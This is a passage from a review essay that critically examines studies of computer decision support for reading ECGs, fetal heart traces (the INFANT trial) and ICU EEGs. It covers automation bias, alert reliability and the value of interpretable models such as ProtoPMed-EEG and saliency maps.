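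Most of the ECGs carried a computer diagnosis with a "certainty index for a STEMI". The researchers generated this percentage at random within a low (0–20%), medium (30–60%) or high (80–100%) range. The other ECGs had no index and served as controls.

Knoery and colleagues conclude that the index improved accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.063, but that a high index reduced it. Their own counts contradict the first half of that conclusion. The participants gave 3,262 answers, 2,442 of them right. With an index they were right in 1,868 of 2,535 answers, which leaves 574 right answers out of 727 without one. The percentages for the three levels in this table follow from the published odds ratios:

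| Certainty index | Answers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79.0 |
| Any | 2,535 | 73.7 |
| Low | 815 | 81.2 |
| Medium | 906 | 74.8 |
| High | 814 | 64.9 |

Accuracy was therefore about five points lower with the index than without it, a statistically significant difference. The published 1.063 seems to come from a comparison made the wrong way round. An index accompanied 81.3% of the wrong answers and 76.5% of the right ones, and 81.3 divided by 76.5 is 1.063.

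These results don't establish that the index did harm. The number of answers at each level is close to a multiple of 91, which suggests that everyone saw the same eight ECGs without an index, the same nine with a low one, and so on. If the nine ECGs with a high index happened to be harder, accuracy on them would have been lower regardless of the index. Knoery and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between indexes that fitted the ECG and indexes that didn't, which points to difficulty as the cause. If the percentages had swayed the participants, a high index should have helped on a real STEMI and hurt on a normal ECG.

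They suggest that a low index creates doubt, which makes people read the ECG more carefully. That is possible, but a 5% certainty of STEMI can also be read as close to a firm statement that the patient does not have one, which was right for two-thirds of the ECGs in the survey. A better experiment would show different readers the same ECG with different percentages.

### Alternatives built from the reader's own annotations

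*A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that, like KARDIO, has a person read the trace. Cairns and colleagues reason that people recognise waves in a noisy signal better than computers do, but that computers are better at comparing findings with a long list of criteria.

The program leads the reader through the ECG with questions and prompts. The reader marks features and enters measurements, and the program compares these with a file of written criteria for each diagnosis. It suggests every diagnosis for which at least half of the criteria match, and the reader then decides.

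Suppose the file has four criteria for atrial fibrillation and the reader gets two of them wrong. The other two still match, so atrial fibrillation stays on the list. KARDIO would have excluded it after a single mismatch. But loose matching also admits diagnoses that the patient doesn't have, and some lists had twelve entries.

To test the program, Cairns and colleagues recruited 49 people, including junior doctors, students and conference delegates. Each was supposed to read five ECGs in the usual way and five with the program, but 14 did not use both methods. Readers were right 42.6% of the time without the program and 51.4% with it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

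Even that gain is doubtful. In the 139 readings that the paper breaks down by how many suggestions the program made, readers were right 58 times (42%), the same rate as without the program. The paper doesn't reconcile this figure with the 51.4%. Cairns and colleagues also note that overall accuracy was no better than in an earlier study that used the same questions and prompts but had different participants and no suggested diagnoses.

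The lists contained the right diagnosis in only 53 of the 139 readings (38%), a situation that Novotny and colleagues' experiment left out. The paper reports that the program suggested the right diagnosis more often than the readers gave it on seven of the ten ECGs, but none of those differences was statistically significant. On the ECG with supraventricular tachycardia, the readers did better by a statistically significant 50 percentage points.

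Some of the failures clearly happened because the program did not take the height of the QRS complex as input. This height is central to the criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy, so the program could not match them properly. Because the criteria are in a readable file, the team could find the gap and propose a fix. They also suggest giving more weight to the more important criteria and using an accurate measurement program to fill in some of the annotations.

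Cairns and colleagues conclude that showing as many as seven suggestions improves accuracy, because readers were right in seven out of ten readings (70%) when the list had seven entries. With eight entries they were right in two out of eight, so the peak at seven is almost certainly noise.

Readers took about ten and a half minutes per ECG with the program and less than two minutes without it. With practice, they became a little over two minutes faster on average, but few emergency departments could spare the extra time still needed. Making the reader state every finding may be a good way to prevent anchoring, since the reader commits to the evidence before seeing a diagnosis. A hospital would want much stronger evidence of benefit before having doctors spend that much time on each ECG.

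### Advice from a learned program

Newer experiments use the output of real networks. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called MyoECG to detect cardiomyopathy, or disease of the heart muscle. Six cardiologists with 3 to 11 years of experience read 403 ECGs, 260 of them from patients with the disease. A month later they reread the ECGs in a new order, this time with the network's probability and yes-or-no classification.

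| | Cardiologists alone | Cardiologists with MyoECG |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (%) | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Accuracy (%) | 64.6 | about 74 |

The six cardiologists corrected 317 of their wrong readings and changed 100 right ones to wrong. Each made more corrections than new mistakes. Doctors change some of their answers on any second reading, as the cardiologists in the 1991 European study did, but random changes should not produce three times as many corrections as new mistakes. Practice could account for part of the gain, because the reading with MyoECG always came second and nobody read the ECGs twice without it.

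MyoECG alone classified 82.9% of the ECGs correctly, so the cardiologists would have scored higher by accepting every classification. The comparison of EchoNext with cardiologists had a similar result. In both cases, doctors who overruled the network were wrong more often than not. Oversight can therefore fail when doctors reject good advice, as well as when automation bias leads them to accept bad advice. A probability gives them little help in telling good advice from bad, especially for a disease that they can't confirm on the trace.

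Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 new mistakes followed a wrong classification by the network, so their experiment doesn't measure automation bias directly. The network's advice was also unusually reliable because nearly two-thirds of the patients in the experiment had cardiomyopathy. In a large American collection where 2.4% of patients had it, only 11% of the network's positive calls were right. A cardiologist who had learned to trust the network in the experiment would need to treat a positive call in that population as a reason to order a scan rather than as a diagnosis.

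Few experiments vary how much of the reasoning doctors can see. In a small exploratory study, Baum, Wienkop and colleagues (2025) compared a full written diagnosis, an ECG with the relevant segments marked, and a bare ECG, and found that support improved accuracy. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings. They did this alone, with an opaque program, and with a transparent one. When they used the transparent program for a targeted check of the scoring, their median performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better than with the opaque one. This is more direct evidence for showing the reasoning than any of the ECG experiments provide. But the sample was small, the timing of the help also affected the results, and the study judged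 the specialists' marks against the same clinical standard that the program had learned from.

Clinicians seem to value accuracy more than explanations. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in England. They did not trust the automated ECG readings they already had. They valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate.

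### What doctors change in practice

Using hospital records, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai, in their ordinary work, had changed 31.3% of the reports from GE's rule-based program. The sample covered 104 physicians, but eight of them had signed half of the ECGs. The researchers excluded physicians who altered more than 95% of their reports.

Physicians changed the computer's report more often when the heart rate was higher (an average of 86 beats a minute in changed reports and 80 in unchanged ones) and when the QRS complex was wider (103 ms and 97 ms). Both are signs of a more complicated ECG. The time of day made little difference. Physicians changed 32.0% of reports on ECGs recorded outside normal hours and 30.4% of the rest, so there is no sign here that tired or hurried staff accepted more reports unchanged.

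Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues describe this as a rise with experience, but the most experienced group's rate was much closer to the least experienced group's than to the middle group's. Eight people were responsible for half the data, so the habits of one or two physicians could have produced the pattern.

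The physicians added missing findings as well as deleting false ones. They added "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports, more than any other term, and raised the number of reports that mentioned an electronic ventricular pacemaker from 446 to 2,036. Nothing on the printout prompts a doctor to look for an omitted finding, so these physicians were evidently reading the trace as well as the report. However, they deleted terms for reduced blood supply and infarction 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The program may report these conditions too often, but physicians may also be less likely to look for an infarction that the program has not reported.

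The edit rate can't measure automation bias, because nobody checked whether the reports that physicians left unchanged were correct or contained errors they had accepted. Chiu and colleagues also counted any difference in the text as a change, so some edits may have altered only the wording.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish study of primary care, reviewed the ECGs of 988 patients whom a program had labelled as having one of these rhythms, and found that 89 had neither. The primary care doctors had left 36 of the 89 errors (about 40%) uncorrected, even though both rhythms have written definitions that a doctor can check against the trace. That rate is close to the rate at which Novotny and colleagues' non-cardiology fellows accepted wrong suggestions, although the doctors, ECGs and errors were all different. Twelve of the patients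 received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, for a condition they did not have.

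## The INFANT trial: a knowledge-based system for fetal heart monitoring in labour

INFANT, a trial in the UK and Ireland, tested a rule-based program for monitoring babies during labour. It measured patient outcomes, whereas the experiments on ECG reading measured only whether answers were correct. About 47,000 women took part, and babies monitored with the program did no better than those monitored without it.

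### The cardiotocogram

A cardiotocogram (CTG) is a continuous trace of the fetal heart rate and the mother's contractions. Each contraction reduces the flow of blood to the placenta and can squeeze the umbilical cord, so the fetus is briefly short of oxygen and has to recover before the next one. According to Keith's *Intelligent fetal monitoring and decision support in the management of labour* (1993), a fetus that can't recover starts to burn its sugar reserves without oxygen, which makes its blood acidic. Once the pH is below about 7.0, further falls lead to brain damage and eventually death.

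Clinicians look for signs of this in four features of the heart rate:

| Feature | What it is | How clinicians usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The rate between temporary changes | 110–160 beats per minute is normal |
| Variability | Small fluctuations around the baseline | A flat trace is worrying if it lasts |
| Accelerations | Brief rises | Reassuring |
| Decelerations | Brief falls | More worrying if they are deep, long or lag behind the contractions |

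If the trace worries clinicians, they can test the acidity of a drop of blood from the baby's scalp (fetal blood sampling) or deliver the baby by forceps or caesarean section.

The features depend on one another, so one misreading can reverse the meaning of a trace. Keith describes a labour with an unstable baseline. Two experienced clinicians saw a normal baseline with decelerations and recommended a blood sample. A third saw a low baseline with accelerations, which is much less alarming, and recommended no action. The staff attending the labour had taken a sample, and its pH of 7.15 led to an immediate caesarean.

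Such disagreements are common. The review *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* describes a study in which agreement on abnormal traces was only 0.59 among senior obstetricians and 0.51 among junior ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The juniors were 30% more likely to recommend a caesarean. Another study in the review found that experience made little difference.

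Staff can also be slow to notice an abnormal trace. *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of 38 babies who had been severely short of oxygen at birth with 120 others. The trace was abnormal for 87% of the first group and 29% of the second. Staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderate abnormality and 128 to recognise a severe one. If slow recognition was the main problem, a program that monitored the trace continuously ought to help.

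### Four hundred rules and seventeen experts

Engineers and obstetricians in Plymouth began building such a program in 1989. *Multicentre Validation of an Intelligent System for Managing Labour* (Keith, Beckley and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype with two stages. Numerical algorithms and a small neural network first measured the features of the trace. An expert system then combined these features with the woman's history and the events of the labour, and applied more than 400 rules to recommend what to do. The network was the only learned part. In his thesis, Keith describes trying networks on the whole trace and on decelerations, and using hand-designed algorithms for the baseline, variability, accelerations and contractions.

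The prototype could explain the reasoning behind its recommendations. Keith and colleagues wanted clinicians to treat its advice like a discussion with an experienced colleague, not follow it blindly. This is the usual argument for explicit knowledge bases, applied to a decision that staff may have to make within minutes.

To test the prototype, the team asked 17 experts from 16 British centres to review 50 difficult labours twice, at least a month apart. A referee pulled each trace out of a closed box in 15-minute segments, so the experts could not see what came next. For each segment, they chose a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (immediate delivery), and if they asked for a blood sample, the referee gave them a result. The program reviewed the same labours.

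Keith and colleagues call the program's performance "indistinguishable from the experts'", which is fair, but partly because the experts differed so much. After allowing for chance, the median expert's agreement with the others was 0.39. The program's was 0.31, lower than all but three of the 17 experts. At least one reviewer recommended an immediate caesarean in 31 of the 50 labours. The program recommended one in 11 labours, while one expert did so in 13 and another in 25. At least 15 experts agreed with each caesarean the program recommended, and it recommended no unnecessary intervention in the 11 labours that had ended normally with a healthy baby.

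The program's caution also meant that in four labours it called for delivery later than most experts did, or not at all. In two of these, it failed to treat a sudden fall in the baseline, from 160–180 beats a minute to 90–110, as a severe event. The team traced all four failures to two rules and found that changing them would correct the four cases without altering any other. Few developers of a neural network could locate a fault so precisely. But this result came from the same 50 labours that had exposed the fault, so only new cases could show whether the changes worked in general.

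Results from later tests on old recordings looked even better. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016) describes one study of labours that ended in stillbirth, in which the program recognised the problem more than six hours before the staff acted and more than two hours before the experts who reviewed the traces.

### What the midwife saw

The version in the trial, sold by the Plymouth company K2 Medical Systems, did less than the prototype. It ran on a bedside computer that displayed the CTG and the labour notes. It showed the baseline, variability, accelerations, decelerations, contractions and signal quality, and gave a coloured alert if the overall pattern was abnormal: blue for mild, yellow for moderate and red for severe.

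A midwife who doubted a red alert could therefore compare the program's measurements with the trace. But the program no longer recommended any action, so it had no advice to explain. Its alerts also did not take into account how long the labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing or whether the baby had passed meconium (its first faeces) into the surrounding fluid, all of which can change how a clinician interprets the same heart rate. The trial tested only the readable alerts, which were part of what the prototype's 400 rules had provided.

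### Results for 46,000 births

*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial. Between January 2010 and August 2013, 24 maternity units enrolled women who were at least 35 weeks pregnant and whom staff had judged to need continuous monitoring. A computer randomly assigned each woman to cardiotocography (CTG) with or without the program's alerts. Staff knew which group each woman was in. They were trained to use the software but got no extra training in responding to an abnormal trace.

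The main outcome combined deaths with serious illness that might have come from a lack of oxygen during labour.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 23,263 | 23,351 |
| Any poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) |
| – Stillbirth during labour | 1 | 2 |
| – Death within 28 days | 6 | 4 |
| – Disturbed brain function, treated by cooling | 18 | 21 |
| – At least 48 hours in a neonatal unit, with signs of compromise at birth | 147 | 144 |
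| Caesarean section | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Forceps or other instrumental delivery | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Fetal blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% |

The risk of a poor outcome with alerts was 1.01 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). The program could plausibly have prevented one poor outcome per 1,000 births or caused nearly two. It also did not achieve the hoped-for reduction in unnecessary operations. Two of the investigators held shares in K2, so a bias against the program seems unlikely.

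When the children were two, parents of about 6,700 of them completed a questionnaire on development. The average score was 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and each group had four children with cerebral palsy. This part of the trial is weaker because only about half the families approached gave usable answers. The published comparison also excludes children who had a poor outcome at birth, who were the most likely to have been harmed.

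Brocklehurst and colleagues had also worried that midwives would leave women alone and rely on the machine to monitor the trace, a risk related to automation bias. To check for this, they counted how often staff identified themselves to the bedside computer by thumbprint. The rate was 4.2 times an hour in both groups, so there was no sign that this had happened.

### Whether staff already knew

The trial was based on the idea that much poor care comes from failing to recognise an abnormal trace. To check this, a panel of senior clinicians reviewed the records of 71 babies who had a poor outcome and acidic blood in the umbilical cord. They judged that better care might well have changed the outcome for 14 of the 35 babies in the group with alerts and 13 of the 36 in the group without. In most of these cases, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but made the wrong decision about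 what to do.

This finding supports two explanations: the alerts were of little use because they told staff about problems they had already seen, and staff did not act properly on what they knew. It also suggests that the prototype's advice, which came with reasons, might have been more useful than the coloured alerts, but the trial did not test this.

The timing of births also suggests that the alerts did not lead staff to deliver babies sooner. After the trial, the researchers ran the software on the control group's traces to find out when it would have raised alerts. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups, although staff in the control group had not seen the alerts.

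Staff responded to the alerts in small ways. They took more blood samples, and yellow alerts were 13% less frequent when staff could see them. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have reduced the dose of oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, before the trace got worse. They have no direct evidence for this, and the changes in care had no measurable effect on the babies.

The comparison may also have understated the program's benefit, because the same staff looked after women in both groups. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a recent review, calls the results questionable because staff who saw the alerts in some labours may have become better at reading traces in others. The investigators had foreseen this, but expected the program to help most where clinicians were poor at recognising patterns and would not improve with practice. Assigning whole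 hospitals to one method or the other would have avoided the problem.

### How good the alerts were

Many alerts were wrong. An expert on the trial team checked the last red alert on 473 readable traces:

| Cause of the last red alert | Traces |
|---|---|
| A valid concern about the fetus | 276 (58%) |
| The monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate | 128 (27%) |
| The program had misread accelerations | 36 (8%) |
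| Other | 33 (7%) |

Even valid red alerts were seldom followed by harm to the baby. About 11% of labours, some 4,700, had at least one, while only 343 babies had a poor outcome. Even if all 343 poor outcomes had followed a red alert, at least 93% of the labours with a red alert would have ended without one. Staff may have prevented harm in some of these labours, but a midwife would still mostly have seen red alerts followed by healthy babies, and could easily have learned to discount the alerts.

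The program also missed abnormalities. Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, report that the panel considered only 24 of its readings for the 71 babies completely valid. In 28 cases the panel gave the program 6 or less out of 10, mainly because it had overlooked decelerations (15 cases), reduced variability (seven) or contractions that came too often (five). The panel knew that these babies had done badly, so hindsight may have made the abnormalities look more obvious than they were during labour. Even so, the program did far worse than the tests on old recordings had suggested it would.

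Most of these faults occurred before any rule about severity applied. A program that measures the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's, or overlooks a deceleration, will give the wrong alert however good its criteria are. Measurement seems to have been the weak point, as with the PR interval on an ECG. It was also the part of the system that used neural networks, alongside hand-written algorithms, and the published results don't show which was at fault.

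According to *A systematic review of automated pre-processing, feature extraction and classification of cardiotocography*, some national guidelines have much more cautious criteria than others for calling a trace normal, and the cautious criteria can lead to more caesareans. A trace may also contain too little information about the baby's condition for any criteria to work well. Research in the 1980s found that the CTG was a poor predictor of the acidity of the baby's blood at birth.

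The missed abnormalities are compatible with the panel's findings on care, because staff could recognise an abnormality that the program missed and then make the wrong decision. The researchers don't report how often this happened. Where it did, even a perfect detector would not have helped much.

### How many babies the program could have saved

The easiest explanation to check is that the trial had too few events. The investigators had expected three poor outcomes per 1,000 births and found seven, so the trial could detect smaller effects than planned. However, most of the extra events were stays in a neonatal unit, which made up 291 of all 343 events. Only 13 were deaths, far too few to compare.

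The panel judged that better care might have changed the outcome for 38% of the 71 babies whose records it reviewed. If the same share applies to all affected babies, a program that corrected every such failure would cut poor outcomes by at most 38%. The trial's confidence interval makes a reduction of more than 18% unlikely, so INFANT's program probably prevented less than half of the preventable cases. It might have prevented a third of them, which would cut poor outcomes by about 13%, but a trial would need roughly 300,000 births to detect that reduction reliably.

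INFANT is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from this program, probably because of both unreliable alerts and poor decisions by staff who had already seen the problem. It is much weaker evidence about readable programs in general. The trial compared readable alerts with no alerts, so it doesn't show whether an opaque program would have done better or worse.

### Learned classifiers for the CTG

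By 2021, only three randomised trials had compared computer with human interpretation of the CTG, according to *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*. All three programs used hand-designed features, generally to reproduce international guidelines, so no deep network had yet been tested this way. Brocklehurst and colleagues cite two trials of decision support besides their own. In one, with 7,730 women, the system also used the fetal ECG and did not reduce acidity in cord blood. The other suggested a benefit but had only 220 women.

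The same 2021 paper cites a review's comment that a program which imitates human reading is like a "second evaluator with similar instructions". The paper argues that, to be worth having, a program should use features of the trace that people don't notice. This is an argument for learned classifiers. Developers could avoid copying clinicians' disagreements by fitting a network to the baby's condition at birth, much as the developers of EchoNext fitted theirs to ultrasound scans.

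The labels would be much harder to collect than they were for EchoNext. Only 39 of INFANT's 46,614 babies were treated by cooling. Umbilical cord blood gives a more common measure, but 38% of the babies had no recorded cord-artery pH. Treatment also distorts the labels. If staff see an alarming trace and deliver the baby quickly, the baby may be healthy, and a network trained on that outcome would learn that the trace was harmless.

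*Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool* (Tome, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the usability of a tool for labour triage. INFANT's software had already passed that stage and matched experts on recorded labours, but it did not improve outcomes for the babies. A deep network for the CTG would need a trial like INFANT, preferably with one arm using the readable alerts.

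## Explaining a learned EEG classifier by similar cases

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use it to monitor critically ill patients, who can have seizures without visible convulsions. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a neural network that classifies these recordings and displays similar ones that experts have labelled. The network contains no written medical criteria, so a doctor who doubts its answer has to compare the patient's recording with the labelled ones instead of checking a rule.

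### Patterns that experts disagree about

Among severely ill patients whose doctors order an EEG because of altered consciousness, about 20% turn out to have seizures, and every further hour of seizures raises the risk of disability or death. Nearly 40% of monitored patients have patterns that resemble seizures, and these also seem to do harm if they last. ProtoPMed-EEG sorts recordings into six classes:

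| Class | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| Seizure | Abnormal activity that usually changes in speed, shape or location as it goes on |
| Lateralized periodic discharges (LPDs) | Sharp waves at nearly regular intervals, mainly on one side of the brain |
| Generalized periodic discharges (GPDs) | The same on both sides |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity (LRDA) | Slow waves, at most about four a second, in an unbroken series, mainly on one side |
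| Generalized rhythmic delta activity (GRDA) | The same on both sides |
| Other | Anything else, including a normal EEG |

The boundaries between these classes are vague. *Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns and Seizures in Hypoxic–Ischemic Encephalopathy* gives the example of generalized discharges that repeat 1 to 2.5 times a second without changing, which may or may not be a seizure. Doctors can try an antiseizure drug, but an improvement in the EEG alone doesn't prove that the discharges were a seizure. The patient would also have to become more alert, which is almost impossible to judge in a comatose patient. No test settles the question the way an echocardiogram settles whether a heart is weak.

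Barnett and colleagues therefore used experts' votes as the right answer. Their 50,697 recordings came from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, and 124 raters from 18 centres labelled them. Two raters chose the same class only 52% of the time, and a rater matched the majority 65% of the time. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, five reviewers agreed on 70.5% of labels. However, about four-fifths of the recordings in that study had no epilepsy-like abnormality, which should have made agreement easier.

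### From the signal to a class

The formulas appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022). The computation has three steps.

ProtoPMed-EEG first turns the signal into a list of numbers, using most of SPaRCNet, an opaque network trained on the same collection of recordings. Without its last layer, SPaRCNet converts 10 seconds of EEG into 255 numbers. ProtoPMed-EEG processes 50 seconds in five pieces and joins the results into a list of 1,275 numbers, none of which has a medical name.

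It then compares this list with the lists for 45 stored recordings, called prototypes:

similarity = 64 × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in a space with 1,275 dimensions. The similarity is 64 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each class has five prototypes of its own. The other fifteen each belong to two classes, with one prototype for each possible pair, and represent recordings that fall between the two, such as between a seizure and LPDs.

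The prototypes start as arbitrary points that training moves. At intervals, the training program replaces each point with the nearest recording that at least 20 experts have labelled. The recording on the screen is therefore the one the network used in the comparison.

In the last step, each prototype adds to or subtracts from the score of each class:

class score = similarity₁ × affinity₁ + … + similarity₄₅ × affinity₄₅

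The affinity is a weight that sets how strongly a prototype counts for or against a class. It starts at 1 for the prototype's own class or classes and −1 for the others, and training then adjusts it. A standard formula converts the six scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Barnett and colleagues show a screenshot in which the network classifies a recording as LPDs. The similarity scores in it omit the factor of 64, so the highest possible score is 1.

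| Prototype shown | Similarity | Affinity | Added to the LPD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The third prototype resembles the patient's EEG least but adds the most to the score, because its affinity is higher. A doctor who looked only at the closest match would miss this. The 42 prototypes not on the screen also affect the result.

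Barnett and colleagues say that the explanation has "perfect fidelity" to the network's reasoning, because the prediction comes from the same similarities that the clinician sees. This is true of the last two steps, but the first is as opaque as SPaRCNet, and they concede that a clinician still has to infer how much the height or spacing of the discharges counted towards the similarity. The additive model for structural heart disease has the same limitation, since its addition is easy to follow but a network computes most of the scores it adds.

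A doctor can compare the patient's EEG with the prototype by eye, and if the two look nothing alike, the classification deserves little trust. This takes less expertise than applying a definition, but it is less exact, because two EEGs may look alike to a non-specialist and still differ in something important, such as how fast the discharges repeat.

The two-class prototypes resemble KARDIO's reports of two diagnoses when the ECG did not distinguish between them. Barnett and colleagues suggest that LPDs which match a prototype halfway between LPD and seizure tend to be faster and more harmful than LPDs which match a pure LPD prototype, and might justify stronger drugs. They did not test whether doctors who had this information treated patients better.

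### Accuracy against the opaque network

The natural comparison is with SPaRCNet itself. The table gives the AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average positive predictive value over all sensitivity levels.

| Class | AUROC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUROC, SPaRCNet | AUPRC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUPRC, SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
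| LPDs | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPDs | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| LRDA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GRDA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Both networks had a low average positive predictive value for seizures, about 25%. Most seizure alarms would therefore be false, at least with the mix of recordings in this test.

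Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the paper's senior authors, said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2024) that "the interpretable model was actually more accurate", but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's significance test (P<0.0001) suggests. The test set had 35,740 recordings from only 761 patients, and recordings from one patient tend to resemble each other. When the researchers resampled whole patients instead of single recordings, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUROC in only 77% of the resamples, below the usual standard of at least 95%.

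The two models also differed in more than interpretability. ProtoPMed-EEG used 50 seconds of signal, while SPaRCNet was designed for 10, and ProtoPMed-EEG's training started from SPaRCNet's finished weights. Either difference could account for a gain of 0.02. The results do support the conclusion that adding prototypes to the end of a good opaque network did not reduce accuracy. On 1,500 recordings from another Boston hospital, labelled by ten different experts, ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUROC fell to 0.85 and its AUPRC to 0.61.

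### Eight readers

To test whether the system helps people, Barnett and colleagues invited 13 clinicians, of whom eight finished the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician, and doctors from fields such as neurology, stroke medicine and dermatology. None was an EEG specialist. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the system, and received no feedback. With the system, they saw the patient's EEG beside one similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes.

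With the system, readers' average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and every reader improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Readers recognised 65% of seizures, up from 45%. They took 32 seconds per recording with the system and 25 without it, an increase far smaller than the ten minutes per ECG that Cairns and colleagues' questions required.

Practice explains little of the gain. Five readers worked alone first and did 27 points better with the system. The three who had the system first did 20 points better with it. If practice helped everyone equally in the second session, it added three or four points and the system added about 23. Such a large effect is convincing even with eight readers, but the recordings were easier than those in an intensive care unit. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed and included equal numbers of each class.

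The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy on the 100 recordings or the readers' accuracy on those it misclassified. The fellows in Novotny and colleagues' ECG experiment accepted 31% to 42% of wrong suggestions that came without explanation, and a similar count here would have shown whether seeing an example makes readers more or less careful. If the network mistakes a seizure for LPDs, it will show the reader a recording of LPDs that it found similar to the patient's, and the resemblance may make the mistake more believable.

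Agreement between pairs of readers rose from 47% to 62% when they had the system. Some of that increase would occur simply because readers gave more correct answers. Readers who follow the same network will also agree when it is wrong, so greater agreement is not separate evidence of better reading.

The design does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction either, because readers had both or neither. The whole gain could have come from the bar chart, and one reader wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities". The prototypes may also have served as reference pictures for readers who had learned the patterns only from basic training materials. In that case, six well-chosen examples on paper might have produced part of the gain without any network. Separating these effects would require one group of readers with only the probabilities and another with only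 labelled examples.

According to Duke's press release, the readers did better than people who had used a similar black box in a previous study. Because this compares two studies rather than two randomly chosen groups, differences in the readers or the recordings could explain the result. Kraft's experiment came closer to isolating the effect of transparency, because the same sleep specialists used both an opaque and a transparent program. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2026), Rudin, Barnett and others extended the method to the brief discharges that help doctors diagnose epilepsy.

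### Saliency maps on the ECG

Most attempts to explain ECG networks use saliency maps instead of examples. Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*, present a saliency method for photographs of paper ECGs. It calculates how much a small change in each pixel's colour would change the network's output, and marks the most influential pixels in purple. On an ECG with atrial fibrillation, it marked the irregular peaks and the baseline where the P waves should have been. It can also show why the network ruled a condition out. For a patient without fibrillation, it marked the P wave before each QRS complex.

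Three heart-rhythm specialists marked the features they would use to recognise atrial flutter and early ventricular beats. The correlation between their marks and the program's was 0.96 for flutter and 0.94 for early beats. This is strong evidence that the program's marks look right to experts for these two conditions, but it doesn't establish that the network used the marked features as the experts would.

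In one of the researchers' own examples, a scan with a slow heart rate, the map marked the long flat stretches between beats. After they added shadows to the image and retrained the network to cope with them, the map marked the peaks instead. A slow rate means long gaps between peaks, so a cardiologist could find a good reason for whichever map appeared.

The maps also failed when the classifier did. Before the retraining, shadows caused an incorrect map for right bundle branch block. A strange map could warn the doctor of a bad classification, but Gliner and colleagues did not test whether doctors notice. They propose an experiment comparing physicians who receive only the AI's diagnosis with physicians who also receive the map. The EEG study did not include such a comparison.

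Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 such methods on networks trained with 871,273 ECGs. All the networks were accurate, with AUROCs above 0.95 on nine diagnoses. The researchers trained each network ten times from different random starting points, then compared the maps for the same ECG. The average correlation between maps ranged from 0.29 to 0.82, depending on the method. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the networks, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features. But maps from different families of methods also had little in common when they explained the same network and the same ECG, so they can't all accurately show what the network did.

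They also replaced the weights of a network for atrial fibrillation with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should then no longer resemble the original. For three of the 12 methods, the maps still resembled the originals somewhat even after the whole network was random. One of the three was SmoothGrad, whose maps had been the most consistent between retrained networks. Part of that consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG rather than from anything the network learned. Another was the plain gradient method. Gliner and colleagues describe it as the method most similar to their own, but they don't report running this test on theirs.

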